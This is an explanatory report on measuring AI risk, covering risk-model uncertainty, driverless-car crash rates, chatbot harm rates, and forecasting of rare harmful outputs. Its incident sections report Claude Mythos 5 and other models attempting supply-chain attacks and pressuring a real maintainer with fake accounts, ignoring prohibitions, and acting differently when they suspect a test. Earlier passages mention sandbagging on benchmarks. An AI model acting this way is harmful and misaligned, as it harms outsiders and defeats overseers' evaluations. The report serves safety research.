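Dividing a risk into steps makes each estimate easier, but it can make the result look more precise than it is. Suppose the ransomware model has six uncertain inputs (counting the two ways of getting in as one input), and each could plausibly be 1.5 times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the plausible range for yearly damage is roughly $114 million to $830 million. If all six are wrong in the same direction, the damage could be as low as $27 million or as high as $3.5 billion.

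Errors in the same direction are quite likely. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so an expert who underestimates one ability will tend to underestimate the other. Murray and colleagues draw all the inputs for each simulation from the same expert, which preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism. But they leave out some connections, such as that a higher chance of success should attract more criminals. They also note that the estimates in every risk model would be too low if an AI system deliberately performed badly on the benchmarks or the testers failed to bring out its full abilities.

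Adding the missing connections means estimating how strongly each pair of inputs that might be related is related. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs have 10 such pairs, and ten inputs have 45. If experts have to guess these strengths, the guesses may add more uncertainty than they remove. The workshop report therefore makes a case for models with fewer inputs when data are poor.

A model also leaves out every path its builders didn't think of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations don't account for ways an attack could succeed that they didn't model, and that their choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so they probably understate the total risk where a few enormous losses account for most of it.

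Jackson and colleagues reply that such estimates can still work as lower bounds, which may be good enough to compare two safeguards against the same attack but not to certify that a system is safe. That is fair, but lower bounds are less helpful for comparing different hazards. Suppose cyberattacks and loss of control have the same true risk, but analysts have modelled half the paths to damage from cyberattacks and only a twentieth of the paths to loss of control. Cyberattacks would look ten times as dangerous, and a funder would give more money to the hazard that was already better understood.

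The workshop's main answer to uncertainty about model structure is to build several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank two safeguards the same way, and a funder often needs only the ranking. If the rankings differ, the funder can see which assumption to study next. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if their numbers came from the same experts or benchmarks.

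Calibration is the hardest problem because nobody can wait for catastrophes to check the forecasts. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. In a randomised trial, some novices could attempt one step of an attack with an AI system's help and others without it, and analysts could compare the difference with the model's prediction. Murray and colleagues want to register such predictions before the trials. One of their cyber models also predicts a substantial rise in certain ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all the tasks in the BountyBench benchmark. Security companies should be able to detect a rise of that size, although they would struggle to prove that AI had caused it. If the rise doesn't occur, analysts will know which estimates to revisit.

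## Rates measured on AI systems

People can measure some likelihoods by counting how often an AI system fails, rather than relying on experts' estimates. Failures in a product in public use give a deployment rate, such as crashes per million miles, while failures in a test give the share of trials that went wrong. Driverless cars have the clearest deployment rates because one company publishes how far its cars have driven.

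### Crashes per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
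| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The crash rates for human drivers come from police records, which miss about 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the missing crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the difference would be 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo also leaves freeways out of the human figures and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human injury rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If a company's cars drove exactly like people in Phoenix, comparing them with San Francisco's human rate would make them look more than three times as safe as human drivers.

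The figures for serious-injury crashes imply only three of them, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, but even 8.8 is only 15% of the human figure.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a separate check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, its researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. They also had to clean up the data. They judged that a typical driver would have reported to the police only 22% of 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' self-driving vehicles.

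Fifty of those reportable crashes involved Cruise cars and ten involved Zoox cars. Nobody can say which company's cars were safer, because the law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily.

### Signs of trouble in conversations

Chatbot companies can count conversations exactly, but it is much harder to tell from a conversation whether anyone was harmed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of problems.

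| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress even if they had never used a chatbot, so the first two rows measure exposure more than harm. A funder would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to such people. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, but didn't publish the original rate. A 65% reduction could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, and the first would leave a hundred times as many bad responses as the second.

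Software has to find the relevant messages, and when they are this rare, its false alarms can easily outnumber its correct finds. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of mania. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag about 1,090 messages, almost eleven times the true number, and only 90 of those flags would be correct.

An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the count, but a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the analyst thought that rate was 0.105% instead of 0.1%, the corrected estimate would fall from 100 messages to 44. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also acknowledges elsewhere that the signs may be spread across several messages, so checking messages one at a time can miss people.

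In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for threats to users' autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In 0.076% of conversations, the chatbot's potential to distort the user's view of reality was rated severe, for example because it confirmed a delusion about a government plot. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

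More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model could meet it and still rate many moderate cases as severe, which would inflate the 0.076% figure.

The average also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers switched to another product, Claude's average would rise even if its replies stayed the same.

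Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they couldn't follow users over time. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs. They consider this a likely lower bound, since people who later regret a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

Neither study gives a rate for misuse. Sharma and colleagues screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, but this screening could miss criminals who hid their intent.

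Even very low failure rates matter for widely used products. A failure that occurs once in a million uses will occur about 1,000 times a day in a product with a billion daily uses. A tester who tried 10,000 typical prompts before release would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it.

### What a clean test proves

A system that passes every trial may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of passing all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. This is the bound already used for the Shuttle's part failures. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

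| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion daily uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

To show that such a product fails less than once a day, a developer would need about three billion clean trials.

Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each city. The same rule gives an upper bound of 0.045 crashes per million miles in Los Angeles, where the cars drove 67.1 million miles. That is well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, where they drove only 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the record there is too short to show that the cars are safer.

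The trials also have to be independent. If a developer runs ten prompts 100 times each and failures depend on the wording, the developer learns very little from those 1,000 trials about how often the system fails when people phrase a request differently.

A funder shouldn't enter these upper bounds in a likelihood column as if they were estimates. If tests had found no instances of any hazard on a list, ranking the hazards by upper bound would put the least-tested one first. That ranking might be a sensible way to decide what to test next, but it wouldn't show which hazard was most likely.

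### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will usually look the same in a test as one that never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to measure the difference. Language models choose each word at random from a set of probabilities, so researchers with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a prompt is to produce a particular harmful answer, even if the prompt has never produced it.

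They then use the riskiest prompts in a sample to work out how the highest risk grows with sample size. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict floods, suggests that each time the number of prompts increases tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest probability should shrink by about the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two thirds.

| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest prompt |
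|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

A developer could therefore test 1,000 prompts that all appear safe and still learn that a much larger set would probably include a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample.

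The tests used Claude models from 2024 and prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts that went from 900 prompts to 90,000. It underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

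Some errors were very large, and the average was a factor of about 50, although mostly between two tiny probabilities. But accuracy to within a factor of ten can be enough to set priorities, as it was in the five-hazard model.

The method has not yet been tested under conditions as hard as real use. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, rather than the chance that it would give any useful instructions. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test prompts resembled those in real use, and that attackers didn't change their prompts in response to the model.

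### Replaying an incident

After a single incident, researchers can measure a rate by recreating the situation many times and counting how often it ends the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after one of its tests went wrong in July 2026.

AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%). In the worst case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people use. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

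In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run from just before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator with no internet access responded to the model's actions, so the model couldn't harm anyone.

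Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. With those edits and an added section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%).

These are conditional frequencies, meaning the probability of an attack given certain information. They can help a funder choose research as well as rank hazards. More evidence that the target was real did not change the probability of an attack, while an explicit prohibition usually prevented one. When the researchers asked the model in a separate conversation whether attacking would harm a real person, it often said yes under the same conditions in which it attacked, so a safety test that only asked questions would have missed the problem.

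To find out whether the behaviour went beyond this case, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
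| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The 60% applies to a model in a hacking exercise, with its cyber safeguards switched off, after earlier attempts at the task have failed. The overall rate depends on how often those conditions occur. If they occurred in one task in 100,000, Mythos 5 would attempt about six attacks per million tasks, and if they occurred in one in ten million, about six per 100 million.

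Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a measured rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth case among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four cases and no others as serious, or one per 120 million.

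The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mainly because most of the extra transcripts gave Claude little opportunity to break into anything. The first rate is more useful for deciding how to run hacking tests, but neither is a rate for ordinary customers.

### Why test rates differ from real ones

Testers often choose difficult cases on purpose. In OpenAI's test of challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, 9% of the updated model's responses fell short, but OpenAI had selected conversations likely to cause failures. Multiplying that 9% by the number of suicidal users would probably greatly overestimate the number of bad responses. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes its testing conditions as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters disabled. Customers normally use models with those filters on.

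A model that recognises a test may also behave differently, which can bias the result in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real victims, which makes the measured rate too high. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses to its actions were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well, which makes the rate too low. The newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect such a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

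Rates also go out of date quickly. The rate fell from 60% in Mythos 5 to 0.3% in Mythos 5.1, while among OpenAI's models it rose from 0% in GPT-5.5 to 7% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% in GPT-6 Astra. A funder who used last year's figure could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. Repeating the same test on each new model helps. UK AISI did this in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which describes testing the model before its public release.

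Even a rate of zero can depend on circumstances. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

A success rate per prompt can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is against deliberate misuse, because a determined attacker can keep trying. If a harmful request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from each refusal and sharing the prompts that work.

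### What remains out of reach

Nobody can measure the frequency of catastrophic loss of control or of an AI-assisted pandemic by waiting for cases. Researchers can measure some of the steps that could lead to such events, such as how often a model ignores a prohibition, but they still need a risk model to turn those results into a probability of catastrophe. Slow changes, such as a society's growing dependence on AI or the concentration of power in a few companies, are hard to divide into separate trials.

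Outside researchers could measure many other hazards if they had better access. They would need:

- the number of conversations or tasks for each product, model version and broad type of use
- the error rates of the classifiers that companies use, and a way to check a random sample of conversations without exposing users' identities
- full transcripts of incidents, including the model's written reasoning
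- continued access to older models, with safeguards both on and off, and to the word probabilities that Jones and colleagues' method uses

For the replay study, Anthropic and AISI agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could read versions without sensitive information. Anthropic also gave METR, an independent evaluator, access for an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's other incidents. But Järviniemi and colleagues lacked details of how the models were trained, so they could only offer hypotheses about why the attacks happened.

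Usage counts would be the easiest to provide, since companies could publish totals without revealing any conversation. Regulators could similarly ask driverless-car companies for their mileage.
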